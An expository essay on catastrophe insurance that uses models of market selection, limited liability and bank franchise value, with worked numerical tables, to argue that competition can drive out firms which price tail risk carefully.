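# Market competition, the neglect of tail risk, and the state as insurer of catastrophes

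## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In insurance, a catastrophe is a loss so large, or one that strikes so many policyholders at once, that ordinary risk pooling cannot absorb it. Common examples are earthquakes, hurricanes, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Tail risk is the chance of a rare and very large loss like these. Private insurers bear part of this risk, governments bear part (often without having promised to), and households and businesses bear the rest. Economists disagree about how to divide it, and one argument for having government bear the largest losses has two steps.

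The argument starts with competition between a firm that works out the true cost of a rare catastrophe and a rival that ignores it. The first firm has to charge for the catastrophe and hold money against it. The rival does neither, so in almost every year it looks like the better business, with lower prices and higher profits. Customers, investors or staff may move to it. Economists call the shift of wealth and market share between firms through competition "market selection". The worry is that market selection works against good modelling of tail risk, because careful firms shrink before the catastrophe they prepared for happens.

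The second step in the argument is that government is the right insurer of last resort, meaning the party that pays when private insurers will not or cannot. This follows if competition leaves catastrophes unpriced and other market failures keep private firms from carrying such losses even when they try. Even a free-market think tank in Washington, the R Street Institute, has made this case for pandemics. Its paper *Insurers can't cover the cost of the pandemic shutdown* argued that only a stable national government can cover losses now by borrowing against future income.

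A reader can accept the claim about competition and still reject the claim about government. Even if careless insurers do drive out careful ones, a regulator could force every insurer to hold enough money for the worst case, and the state would not have to insure anything. Ministers may not judge tail risk any better than executives do, since they also face rivals at elections, and voters see the same run of quiet years that customers see. A state promise to cover losses can even worsen the neglect of tail risk. In an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the insurance economist Scott Harrington argued that when governments guarantee insurers' debts, policyholders have less reason to pick a safe insurer and some insurers have less reason to operate safely.

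The claim about government can also be true on its own. Jaffee and Russell, in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because insurers cannot arrange enough capital to pay for a large loss. Insurers would have this problem even if they all modelled risk very well.

### The parts of a catastrophe premium

Ordinary insurance works because independent losses average out. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, gave the example of identical houses worth $100,000, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. Each house has an expected annual loss of $100, with a standard deviation of about $3,160. Across 10,000 houses that burn independently, the standard deviation of the average loss falls to about $32, so an insurer that collects a little over $100 from each owner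 can be fairly sure of paying every claim. If the same houses stood on one earthquake fault and either all fell together or not at all, the average loss would be as uncertain for 10,000 houses as for one.

The insurer of the houses on the fault therefore needs capital, which is money beyond its expected payments, held so that it can pay when losses are extreme. Investors who supply this money could lose all of it, and they want a higher return than they would get on safe bonds. The premium has to cover that extra return:

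premium = expected loss + cost of holding capital + expenses

This is the standard view in the insurance industry. IRMI's *Explaining the Rising Cost of Homeowners Insurance*, written for people who sell policies, lists the same three components. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *P&C Insurance Industry Qualitative Report*, a business lobby's defence of risk-based pricing, ties the capital component to unexpected loss rather than average loss.

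How much capital an insurer needs depends on the chance of insolvency that its managers or regulator will tolerate. Kousky (2018) explains that insurers usually aim to keep the yearly chance below a fixed level, which European Union rules put at 0.5%, and that the resulting premium rates can seem too high in good years. Under the 0.5% rule, an insurer whose only exposure is one event with a 1% annual chance must hold capital for it, but if the chance were 0.4%, the insurer would need none, however large the loss.

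### Two insurers

If an event causes a loss of 100 and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is 1. A careful insurer holds 100 of capital, at an extra cost of 5 a year (5%), so it must charge about 6, plus a little for expenses. A rival that ignores the event holds no capital and charges 0.5, which covers its expenses and leaves a small profit.

The rival has a 90% chance of getting through 10 years without the loss, an 82% chance of getting through 20, and a 61% chance of getting through 50, which is longer than most careers. Customers cannot tell the two firms apart until the loss occurs, because both issue policies with the same wording and neither has ever failed to pay.

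The careful insurer's position gets worse as the event gets rarer. In the table, the loss stays at 100 and the capital cost at 5, and only the annual chance of the event changes.

| Annual chance of the loss | Expected loss | Premium before expenses | Premium as a multiple of expected loss | Chance of 20 years without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 3% | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 54% |
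| 1% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 51 | 98% |

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening each year, the rival will probably fail within a few years, and the careful insurer's price is not far above the expected loss. If the chance is 0.1%, the careful insurer's price looks exorbitant, and the rival will very likely stay in business until after all its current employees have left.

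Real multiples are lower than the bottom rows suggest. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul studied about 250 catastrophe bonds for the World Bank. Buyers of these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The long-term average multiple was 2.69, according to StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. In the example, that multiple would fit an event with a chance of about 3% a year. Sharing capital between policies also lowers the price. The careful insurer can use the same 100 of capital to cover two unrelated events of the same size, because both strike in the same year only once in 10,000 years. Each policy can then cost 3.5 instead of 6.

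Even so, a high price does not prove that an insurer has modelled the tail well. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, found that premiums were high relative to expected losses, especially just after a catastrophe. He thought the most convincing explanations were obstacles to raising capital and the market power of established reinsurers. Prices also change a lot within a few years. Keys and Mulder (2024) report that American reinsurance prices for property catastrophes doubled between 2018 and 2024, and that homeowners' premiums rose over the same period.

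The example depends most on the assumption that customers cannot see which insurer is safe, and there are decent grounds for it. In *The Economics of Insurance*, a recorded conversation, the economists Tabarrok and Cowen point out that a life insurer's revenue comes early and its costs much later, and Cowen doubts that buyers can monitor its safety well. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, make the same assumption and add that buyers need not care about safety where a guaranty fund pays the claims of failed insurers. They also concede that if customers do know, and the less cautious ones choose the cheaper and riskier firm, it is harder to say that its price is too low. This matters for the example because over 20 years the careful insurer's customer pays 120 and the rival's customer pays 10, a difference larger than the loss of 100. Someone with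 ample savings might reasonably skip the cover altogether, but a loss of 100 would ruin other customers, and they are the ones the rival misleads.

Competition can harm a careful firm without bankrupting it. In Harrington and Danzon's model, an insurer that has spent money building a base of loyal customers will cut its price to keep them, at least for a while, even below its full long-run costs. A few reckless firms can therefore push down everyone's prices, leaving careful insurers with less income to set aside for a catastrophe.

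### Limited liability, moral hazard, reinsurance and backstops

The rival's owners may understand their position. If they had to pay every claim themselves, they would expect to lose money, since they take in 0.5 a year against an expected loss of 1. But under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they put into the firm, and these owners put in almost nothing. They keep the profit in every quiet year and lose only that small stake when the event comes. The firm is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm.

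Moral hazard is the broader term for taking less care because someone else bears the loss. It applies to the rival's owners and to a homeowner who neglects the roof after buying storm insurance.

Reinsurance is insurance bought by insurers. Kunreuther gives the example of a contract under which the insurer pays the first $50 million of losses from a disaster, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above $100 million. Froot found that most insurers have historically bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events.

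A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a set level. It would take over where that reinsurance contract ends. Freyschmidt and co-authors modeled natural disasters, pandemics and cyber catastrophes. In their model, private insurers share the risk of the most extreme events only if government covers the highest layer of losses. On that view, a backstop makes a private market for those risks possible rather than replacing it.

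### Ignorance, neglect and inability to pay

People who say that a market "ignored" a catastrophe may mean that nobody knew about the risk, that firms knew and did not charge for it, or that they charged correctly and still could not have covered the losses. These problems need very different remedies, even though they result in the same damage.

Ignorance of these risks is partly unavoidable. Catastrophe losses tend to be fat-tailed (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2012, *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*), so the worst events can be far larger than any on record. For some dangers, nobody can state an actuarial probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026) describes how it makes the usual weighing of costs and benefits harder. Better data and models can reduce ignorance, but they don't solve the problem when a firm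 already has the right estimate of a risk and leaves it out of its price.

Warren Buffett gave an unusually frank account of that second failing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate he ran and the owner of the reinsurer General Re, more than $2 billion. In a letter that Insurance Journal (2001) printed two months later, he wrote that the whole industry had included terrorism in policies covering other risks and had received no extra premium for it. In *Warren Buffett's 2001 Shareholder Letter*, he attributed this mistake to setting prices by "experience" (past losses) rather than "exposure" (what could happen). But he also admitted that he had recognised the danger beforehand and failed to act, breaking what he called the Noah rule: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does." He added that General Re had been too eager to win and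 keep business. That remark fits the claim about competition well, though Buffett attributed the eagerness to the temperament of able, hard-driving professionals and never wrote that General Re would have lost its customers if it had priced its policies properly.

Buffett also wrote in the November letter that if the attack on New York had been nuclear, insured damage might have reached $1 trillion or more, far beyond the combined capital of the world's insurers. Only the US government, he argued, could viably reinsure terrorism on that scale. The industry could have charged the right premium for decades and still gone under after such an attack. Buffett had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since a federal programme would take the worst losses off insurers' books, but his motive does not affect the comparison between the possible loss and the industry's capital.

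Neglect is harder to tell from ignorance when no one admits to it. Harrington and Danzon tried to do so for American commercial liability insurance in the early 1980s, when prices fell and several insurers later collapsed. Either cause would lead a firm to charge too little, grow quickly and then raise its estimates of past claims, so they looked at which firms did this. Ignorance should show up among new and inexperienced insurers, and moral hazard among firms with weak reasons to stay solvent, which might also use reinsurance to hide how fast they were growing. The evidence favoured moral hazard, but it also pointed to large forecasting errors across the whole industry, so it did not rule out ignorance. Because these claims built up over years, the study bears only indirectly on sudden catastrophes.

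### What anyone can learn about rare events

Years without a loss provide very little information about the chance of one. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the event in the example has a 1% annual chance and that it cannot happen at all. After 50 years without a loss, she should still think there is a 38% probability that the annual chance is 1%. By the usual statistical standard, those 50 years do not even rule out an annual chance of 5%. This is why, as Kunreuther reports, seismologists and risk assessors would like records that cover 100 to 500 years. Any test of the two-step argument has to work around this shortage of data.

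Economists who build models avoid this problem by assuming the probabilities. They can then prove that careless firms gain ground under some conditions, or that careful ones eventually win under others, and identify which assumption makes the difference. A real market may not meet those conditions. Freyschmidt's finding that a backstop is necessary, for instance, holds for a market with the features and numbers assumed in the model.

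Experimenters set the odds, so they know the true risk and can repeat the rare event as often as they like. They can also change one thing at a time, such as whether a player is liable for the full loss. This makes experiments the cleanest way to learn how people treat small chances of large losses. But the stakes are modest and the simulated years pass in minutes, so experiments are weaker evidence of whether a real insurer would lose its customers over two decades.

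Field data come from real firms with money at risk, but catastrophes are rare, so the data are scarce. Tomunen (2021) compared the losses that investors in catastrophe bonds suffered with the losses that actuarial models had predicted. The two were very close, but the standard errors were large, so the models could be accurate or off by a fair amount. Researchers often respond by studying things they can observe every year, such as prices, growth and capital, as Harrington and Danzon did. This gives them a usable sample, but they must then show that a low price reflected neglect of tail risk rather than something else, such as the firm's efficiency.

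Case histories can show what the people in charge knew and why they did nothing, which no data set shows. Buffett's letters are valuable for this, even allowing for hindsight. But people write case histories about disasters, so the cases cannot show how common the pattern is. A careful insurer that lost its customers and closed during a quiet decade leaves nothing to investigate, yet if the claim about competition is right, such firms are the most important evidence. The claim about government lacks a comparison, because no country went through Covid-19 both with and without the state as insurer. The pandemic struck nearly every country at once, so researchers can compare governments' responses, but it was a single pandemic.

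## Models of whether markets weed out wrong beliefs about disasters

The worry that competition works against careful insurers contradicts an older idea in economics, that competition rewards people who judge risks correctly. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they earn profits and disappear if they lose money, whatever their managers intended. Three years later Milton Friedman used the same reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. He wrote that a business whose choices match those of an informed profit maximiser will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while others last only if outsiders keep adding money. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, quote both men and point out that Alchian was more cautious, since he thought a firm needed only to do better than its rivals. An insurer that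 leaves catastrophes out of its prices does better than its careful rivals in almost every year.

Alchian and Friedman were writing about firms. In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama made a similar argument about traders in financial markets. Those who forecast better would grow richer, their trades would have more influence on prices, and prices would move towards their true values. Economists often credit this version to Friedman, wrongly according to Lawrence Blume and David Easley in *The Market Organism* (2006). Blume and Easley named it the "market selection hypothesis", and they and others later worked out when it holds. In most of their models accurate traders eventually win, but this can take centuries when the event is rare.

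### The survival condition

The traders in these models live forever. Each year they decide how much of their wealth to consume and how to divide the rest among contracts that pay out in different circumstances. A market is complete if traders can buy or sell a contract for every possible circumstance. For a single kind of disaster, this takes only two contracts, one that pays $1 if the disaster strikes next year and one that pays $1 if it does not. Traders who disagree about the chance of a disaster can then bet against each other up to the limit of their wealth.

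*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts how the theory developed. In 1992 Blume and Easley took each trader's rules for saving and investing as given, and found that wealth goes to the trader whose rules produce the fastest expected growth in wealth share. Traders have such rules if they save at least as much as anyone else and divide their savings according to the true probabilities. Rational traders with different tastes may not have such rules, and they can lose everything. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and showed that if all are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) then proved more generally that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in complete markets, assuming that total income in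 the economy stays within fixed limits.

The condition for survival combines the two things in one number:

survival index = ln(β) − relative entropy

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to wellbeing next year compared with this year. Relative entropy measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If a disaster has a true yearly chance p and the trader believes the chance is q, then

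relative entropy = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. With probability one, consumption shrinks towards zero for any trader whose index is below the highest in the market.

### A disaster with a 1% yearly chance

The calculation is short for traders with log utility, for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. They save a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide those savings between the contracts in proportion to how likely they think each one is to pay out.

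Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 1%. One trader knows this, and an optimist believes the chance is 0.1%. They are equally patient and start with equal wealth. The accurate trader puts 1% of her savings into the contract that pays in a disaster, and the optimist puts in 0.1%. The contract's market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so $1 of disaster cover costs 0.55 cents before interest. The accurate trader expects that cover to pay 1 cent on average, while the optimist expects 0.1 cents, so in effect the optimist sells her disaster insurance at about half its true value.

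Each year, the optimist's wealth relative to the accurate trader's changes by one of two factors:

- in a quiet year: 0.999 / 0.99 = 1.009, a gain of 0.9%
- in a disaster: 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, a fall to a tenth

The average change in the logarithm is 0.99 × ln(1.009) + 0.01 × ln(0.1), or about −1.4% a year. This is the negative of the relative entropy, so given enough time the optimist is certain to lose almost everything.

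Yet a 50-year period has a 61% chance of containing no disaster, and the optimist then finishes 57% ahead. For the first 68 years, the optimist is more likely to be ahead than behind. A single disaster wipes out this lead, and the optimist would need about 254 years without a disaster to make up for the loss.

The average of the wealth ratio over all possible histories stays at exactly 1, because 0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. A small number of histories with very long quiet periods keep the average at that level, while the ratio drifts towards zero in nearly all the others. Comparing the two traders by expected wealth would therefore miss the selection. Blume and Easley make a related objection to earlier papers that suggested badly informed traders might survive because they take more risk and so earn higher expected returns. Survival depends on the expected growth of the logarithm of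 wealth, which large risks can lower even when they raise the average return.

The market's shift toward the optimist during the quiet years is a reasonable response to the evidence. If the two traders start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds 39% of it after 50 years without a disaster. An observer who initially gave equal odds to a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance, and updated by Bayes' rule, would now give the 1% estimate a probability of 39%. The numbers match because, with log utility, wealth shares change by the same formula as Bayesian probabilities. The price of $1 of disaster cover falls from 0.55 to 0.45 cents for the same reason. Fifty quiet years are evidence for the optimist's view, though in this case they are misleading.

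The optimist also loses less by underestimating the chance of a disaster than a pessimist loses by overestimating it. The table compares traders with different beliefs to the accurate trader when the true chance of a disaster is 1%.

| Believed yearly chance | Relative wealth in a quiet year | Relative wealth in a disaster | Average log change per year | Chance of being ahead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
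| 0 | +1.0% | loses everything | no lower limit | 61% |
| 0.1% | +0.9% | falls to a tenth | −1.4% | 61% |
| 2% | −1.0% | doubles | −0.3% | 39% |
| 4% | −3.0% | rises fourfold | −1.7% | 9% |
| 10% | −9.1% | rises tenfold | −7.1% | 9% |

If the true probability of a disaster is 1%, a pessimist who believes 10% and an optimist who believes 0.1% are both wrong by a factor of 10, but the pessimist loses wealth five times as fast on average, and the losses show up every year. If nobody knew the true figure, even a trader who believes 4% would eventually lose everything to the optimist. Blume and Easley note that selection cannot make a market more accurate than its best-informed trader. If everyone is wrong, prices settle on the belief with the lowest relative entropy with respect to the true probability, which for rare events can be a large underestimate.

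### When accurate traders lose for good

A trader's patience can matter more than the accuracy of their beliefs. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the optimist has 0.97, the difference in ln(β) is 0.021, which is more than the 0.014 the optimist loses through wrong beliefs. The optimist saves more and eventually owns nearly everything. The price of disaster cover then settles at a tenth of its true value, even though the market is complete and one trader had correct beliefs.

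The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley built an example in which two traders can buy only one asset. The asset doubles their money, but one trader believes it will triple it. Both prefer to save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more at each date. The accurate trader starts with half of their combined wealth and has about 2.5% of it at the tenth date. She knows that her rival is wrong but has no way to bet on it. In a similar example, adding a contract that pays in only one state of the world restores the usual result, and the optimist's share of wealth shrinks toward zero instead.

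The example has some bearing on catastrophes, because someone who ignores disasters also overestimates the return on risky assets. But its numbers are artificial, and it works entirely through saving. Traders with log utility and equal patience save the same fraction of their wealth whatever they believe, so optimists among them could not win by saving more. Still, catastrophe markets are far from complete. An insurer that thinks a competitor has left earthquakes out of its prices has few ways to profit from that belief. It could short the competitor's shares if they are listed, but it might have to pay to hold that position for decades.

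Some forms of caution fare badly even in complete markets. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie on traders who consider a range of probabilities plausible and plan for the worst of them, which seems sensible when nobody knows the odds of a danger. If the economy as a whole faces risk, as it does when disasters are possible, competitors who know the true odds drive these traders out of the market, provided the true odds lie inside the traders' range and not at its edge. The cautious traders either refuse the risk and miss the reward for bearing it, or take some of it and act as if the worst probability were the true one.

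Traders who use richer models face a similar penalty. Among Bayesians who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and lose out. Their disadvantage grows only with the logarithm of time. The result also assumes that the simpler model contains the truth, so a simple model that leaves out the catastrophe has no such advantage in the long run.

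### How a few optimists lower the price of disaster risk

Optimists can change a market's prices even when they hold little of its wealth. Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010), in *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied their effect on the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. In the model, most of this premium is compensation for the risk of an economic disaster. They based one group's beliefs on the international record of disasters and the other's on American data alone, where disasters have been relatively mild. The premium was 4.4% when the second, more optimistic group held none of the wealth, and 2.0% when it held 10%.

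A simpler version of the model shows why. Disasters cut consumption by 40%. Pessimists put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1.7%, and optimists put it at 0.1%. A pessimist with no one to trade with would pay about 13 cents a year for $1 of disaster cover, nearly eight times the payout they expect. An optimist would see almost all of that as profit, so optimists sell cover worth up to about 40% of their wealth, even though a disaster could then cut their consumption by 70%.

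This has a large effect on the premium because fear of a disaster rises steeply with the size of the loss. If a pessimist can reduce her loss from 40% to 35%, the premium she demands for holding shares falls by 40%. When optimists hold 10% of the wealth in this version, the premium drops from 4.7% to 2.7%. Chen and colleagues also raised the pessimists' believed chance of a disaster to 2.5%. The premium then began at 6.8% but fell to 4.1% when optimists held 2% of the wealth, because the more worried pessimists were keener to buy cover.

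In the version published two years later, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012) add a warning for anyone estimating the chance of a disaster from market prices, which mostly reflect the beliefs of a small group of optimists. They also find that the premium is probably low and steady in normal times and jumps after a disaster, because the optimists have lost much of the wealth that backed the cover they sold. Such losses could help explain the high reinsurance premiums that Froot found just after catastrophes.

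None of this harms the pessimists, who buy cheap cover from the optimists. The model rules out default, so optimists never sell more cover than they can honour. Underpriced insurance harms customers only if the insurer cannot pay their claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real sellers of disaster cover would probably have to set aside collateral, which would make the trade more expensive.

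### How long selection takes

Chen and colleagues also calculated how wealth would move between the two groups over 50 years. The table compares their results with the log-utility example. In both cases the optimist starts with half the wealth and the more pessimistic belief is correct.

| Disasters in 50 years | Chance, 1% example | Optimist's final share, 1% example | Chance, 1.7% model | Optimist's final share, 1.7% model |
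|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 61.1% | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 9.6% |

Disasters are more common in the 1.7% model, so the optimists' share of wealth is more likely to fall than to rise over 50 years. But they lose much less in each disaster, because the traders in this model are more averse to risk than log-utility traders (relative risk aversion is 4 rather than 1) and so make smaller bets, which move less wealth. Optimists who start with 10% of the wealth still have 6% after one disaster. After 50 years without one, they have 12.2%, and the equity premium has fallen a little further, from 2.7% to 2.4%.

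Mistakes about ordinary growth can be much more costly. The same paper considers traders who expect no economic growth when the true average rate is 2.5% a year. Even if they start with 99% of the wealth, there is a 92.4% chance that they hold less than 1% after 50 years. Traders get evidence about average growth every year, but they get strong evidence about disasters only when one happens.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also studied mistakes about average growth. When investors differed only in their beliefs, those who were wrong eventually vanished, but in his calibrations the process was "excessively slow". This need not conflict with the earlier finding, because the speed of selection depends on the square of the ratio between the error and the yearly volatility of growth. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the error is 2.5 percentage points and volatility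 is 2%. For log-utility traders, that implies an average log loss of about 78% a year, some 55 times the disaster optimist's. An error of half a percentage point would imply about 3%. Selection therefore quickly removes gross errors about everyday matters but takes much longer to remove small ones, and a mistake about a rare disaster counts as small in this sense even when the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10.

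Yan found that if investors also differ slightly in their preferences, one with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs can come to dominate the market. Attitudes to risk matter in his model, unlike in Blume and Easley's, because the economy grows without limit. In practice investors differ in patience and attitude to risk, so it would be rash to infer that an investor who survives in a market for a long time has the right beliefs.

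### Luck and skill

An investor who looks only at past results cannot easily tell a skilled trader from a lucky one. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found conditions under which lucky traders beat skilled ones even in the very long run. His model has a continuum of traders, in effect infinitely many. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so the odds keep changing. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together their beliefs cover every possible value.

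If traders are less averse to risk than log-utility traders, the skilled group loses all its wealth. The share of red draws eventually settles at some number, and the wealth goes to the unskilled traders who happened to believe in that number from the start. As a group, the unskilled traders act as if their beliefs were correct, and they also save more than the skilled group. Prices are still accurate in the long run, even after the skilled traders have lost their wealth, because the surviving traders' beliefs match what happens.

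The result does not apply to a market with a limited number of trader types, where Massari agrees that accurate traders survive. It also offers little reassurance about disasters, because luck can bring prices close to the truth only once the true frequency has become visible, which takes centuries for an event with a 1% yearly chance.

People who pick investments by past performance face a similar difficulty. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considered a trader who always copies the beliefs of whoever has been most successful so far. If the leader keeps changing, the copier is ruined even without transaction costs, because he follows each old leader while she loses ground to the new one. In the example with a 1% disaster, the leader would normally change at the first disaster. A copier would follow the optimist through the quiet years, suffer the loss with her, and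 only then switch to the accurate trader.

### From traders to firms

Firms differ from traders in ways that can speed up selection, reverse it or stop it. Dutta and Radner tested the original claim about firms directly. In their model, investors finance a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random. The manager chooses among projects that differ in average earnings and risk, and decides how much money to pay out and how much to keep. The firm goes bankrupt if its capital reaches zero.

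A profit-maximising manager, who maximises the expected value of payouts, keeps capital only up to a certain level. Extra capital earns less and less, and beyond that level investors would rather have the money, so the manager pays out the excess. Because the firm's capital never grows past that level, a run of losses is certain to exhaust it eventually, and the firm fails. If the manager instead pays out a steady amount below average earnings, capital can keep growing, and the firm has some chance of lasting forever.

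Such a firm gives investors less than the maximum return, but it can still raise money if investors do not demand the full return that the best businesses could generate. Dutta and Radner show that if new firms behave in sufficiently diverse ways, then after a long time practically all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profits, even though new firms enter in every period. This is encouraging for insurance, because the firms that last are the ones that hold a lot of spare capital. But it depends on investors accepting the lower return, since an insurer cannot build up spare capital if its shareholders insist that it pay that capital out to them.

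Results about firms depend on such assumptions. In another model by Blume and Easley, which their survey mentions, firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings, and only profit maximisers survive. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* considers firms with market power, each large enough to affect its rivals. Such a firm may survive better by giving up some profit if this hurts its competitors more than itself. An insurer that prices below cost could fit that description if it can bear the losses longer than the careful firms whose prices it pushes down.

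In the 1% example, an accurate trader whose share of wealth has fallen to 39% can wait for a disaster, and one in the next year would raise that share to 86%. A firm may not be able to wait, because it has fixed costs and may need a minimum amount of business to cover them. Suppose the two traders were insurers, and the accurate one had to close if its market share fell below 40%. It would close after 45 years without a disaster, and a later disaster could not bring it back. The chance of 45 years without a disaster is 64%. Real market shares could also move much faster than 0.9% a year, since customers can switch insurers as soon as they see a lower price.

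New entrants also weaken selection. In the trader models nobody joins the market, so an optimist who loses nearly everything stays poor for a very long time. In an industry, new managers with the same beliefs can raise new money. If a disaster came about once a century and destroyed all the optimistic insurers, and others took five years to replace them, optimists would still be in the market about 95% of the time.

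The accurate trader and a careful insurer differ most in what happens to them when a disaster comes. The trader recovers because she has bought cover from the optimist, who pays in full. The insurer has usually made no such bet with its careless rival. It has to pay its own customers' claims, and it receives nothing from the rival's owners, whom limited liability protects. It may gain the rival's former customers if they still think insurance is worth buying.

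## Models of firms and managers who gain by ignoring the worst case

A trader who underestimates disasters loses money on average, because she has to pay in full when one comes. Many firms and managers do not have to pay in full. A firm may have too few assets to cover the loss, or earn so little that it has little to lose by closing, and managers may earn more by beating their rivals in ordinary years. In economists' models of these situations, people who know the true odds of a catastrophe can still gain by ignoring it, so better data about catastrophes would not change their decisions.

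### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied a firm that can take care to make an accident less likely. Care costs x, and an accident has probability p(x) and causes harm L, so the expected cost to society is x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, so one with ample assets faces this whole cost and chooses the level of care that minimises it. A firm with assets y, smaller than L, can pay at most y. If it cares only about average profit, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

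Suppose a chemical plant without safety equipment has a 2% chance each year of doing $100 million of damage. Basic equipment costs $0.2 million a year and lowers the chance to 1%. Full equipment costs $0.7 million a year and lowers it to 0.4%. The table shows the owner's yearly cost in millions of dollars, which is the cost of the equipment plus the expected payment to victims.

| Owner's assets | No equipment | Basic | Full | Cheapest for the owner |
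|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Full |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.82 | Basic |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.74 | None |

The owner with $30 million runs a plant that is two and a half times as likely to explode as it should be. This owner's costs are $0.6 million a year lower than those of the owner with $100 million, so it can charge less. Richer competitors therefore have a reason to copy it, for example by moving their own plants into subsidiaries with few assets. As in the first step of the argument, competition favours the firm that neglects the catastrophe, but here nobody has misjudged the risk.

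Some of these plants should not operate at all. If a plant earned $0.9 million a year before these costs, it would do more harm than good even with full equipment, yet the owner with $30 million would still make a profit of $0.4 million. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. An owner who buys full equipment is then not liable for any harm. An owner with $60 million would buy it, although the same owner would buy only basic equipment under strict liability. Owners with less than $50 million would still choose to be negligent.

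Firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe also have little reason to insure against one. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average profit buys no cover, even at a fair price. The market for catastrophe cover can therefore be missing because there are too few buyers, rather than because of any failure among insurers.

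The law could make such firms buy insurance. Shavell shows that this leads them to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust premiums to it. If insurers cannot, a fully insured firm takes no care because it bears none of the cost of the harm it causes. The law could also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can exclude firms from activities they ought to be allowed to pursue, because a firm may be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for the worst case.

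In these models the insurer always pays. In practice the insurer also has limited liability, and if it holds as little capital as the careless insurer in the earlier example, compulsory insurance only moves the problem from the plant to the insurer.

### Thin profit margins

A firm with little capital may still want to survive because it expects future profits. Economists call the present value of those profits its franchise value. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had reduced the franchise value of American banks and so encouraged them to take more risk. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, cite his evidence and develop the idea in a formal model.

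Each year a bank in the model takes deposits and chooses between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble pays more if it works but less on average. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors and the regulator closes it. The government insures the deposits, so depositors care only about the interest rate. A bank with no capital of its own does at least as well from prudence if

(a − r)/(1 − d) ≥ t(g − r)/(1 − dt)

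For each $1 of deposits:

- a is the amount that prudent loans return
- g is the amount that the gamble returns if it works
- r is the amount the bank owes depositors, including interest
- t is the chance that the gamble works in a given year
- d is the discount factor, the value today of $1 of profit next year

The left side is the value of earning prudent profits forever, and the right side is the value of earning gambling profits until the gamble first fails.

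Suppose prudent loans return 10% (a = 1.10), a successful gamble returns 12% (g = 1.12), the gamble works 97% of the time and the discount factor is 0.9. The gamble fails about once in 33 years. If the bank's assets are worthless when it fails, the average return is only 8.6%, so gambling is wasteful. Yet prudence is more profitable for the bank only while the deposit rate is below about 3.5%. The next table shows why, in dollars per $100 of deposits.

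| Deposit rate | Value of future prudent profits | Expected gain from gambling this year | Expected loss of future profits | Better choice for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 1.70 | 2.16 | Prudence |
| 3% | 70 | 1.73 | 1.89 | Prudence |
| 5% | 50 | 1.79 | 1.35 | Gamble |
| 8% | 20 | 1.88 | 0.54 | Gamble |

The gain from gambling hardly changes as the deposit rate rises, but the bank has less to lose. If competition pushes the rate from 3% to 5%, a prudent bank starts to gamble, even though its managers know the odds as well as before.

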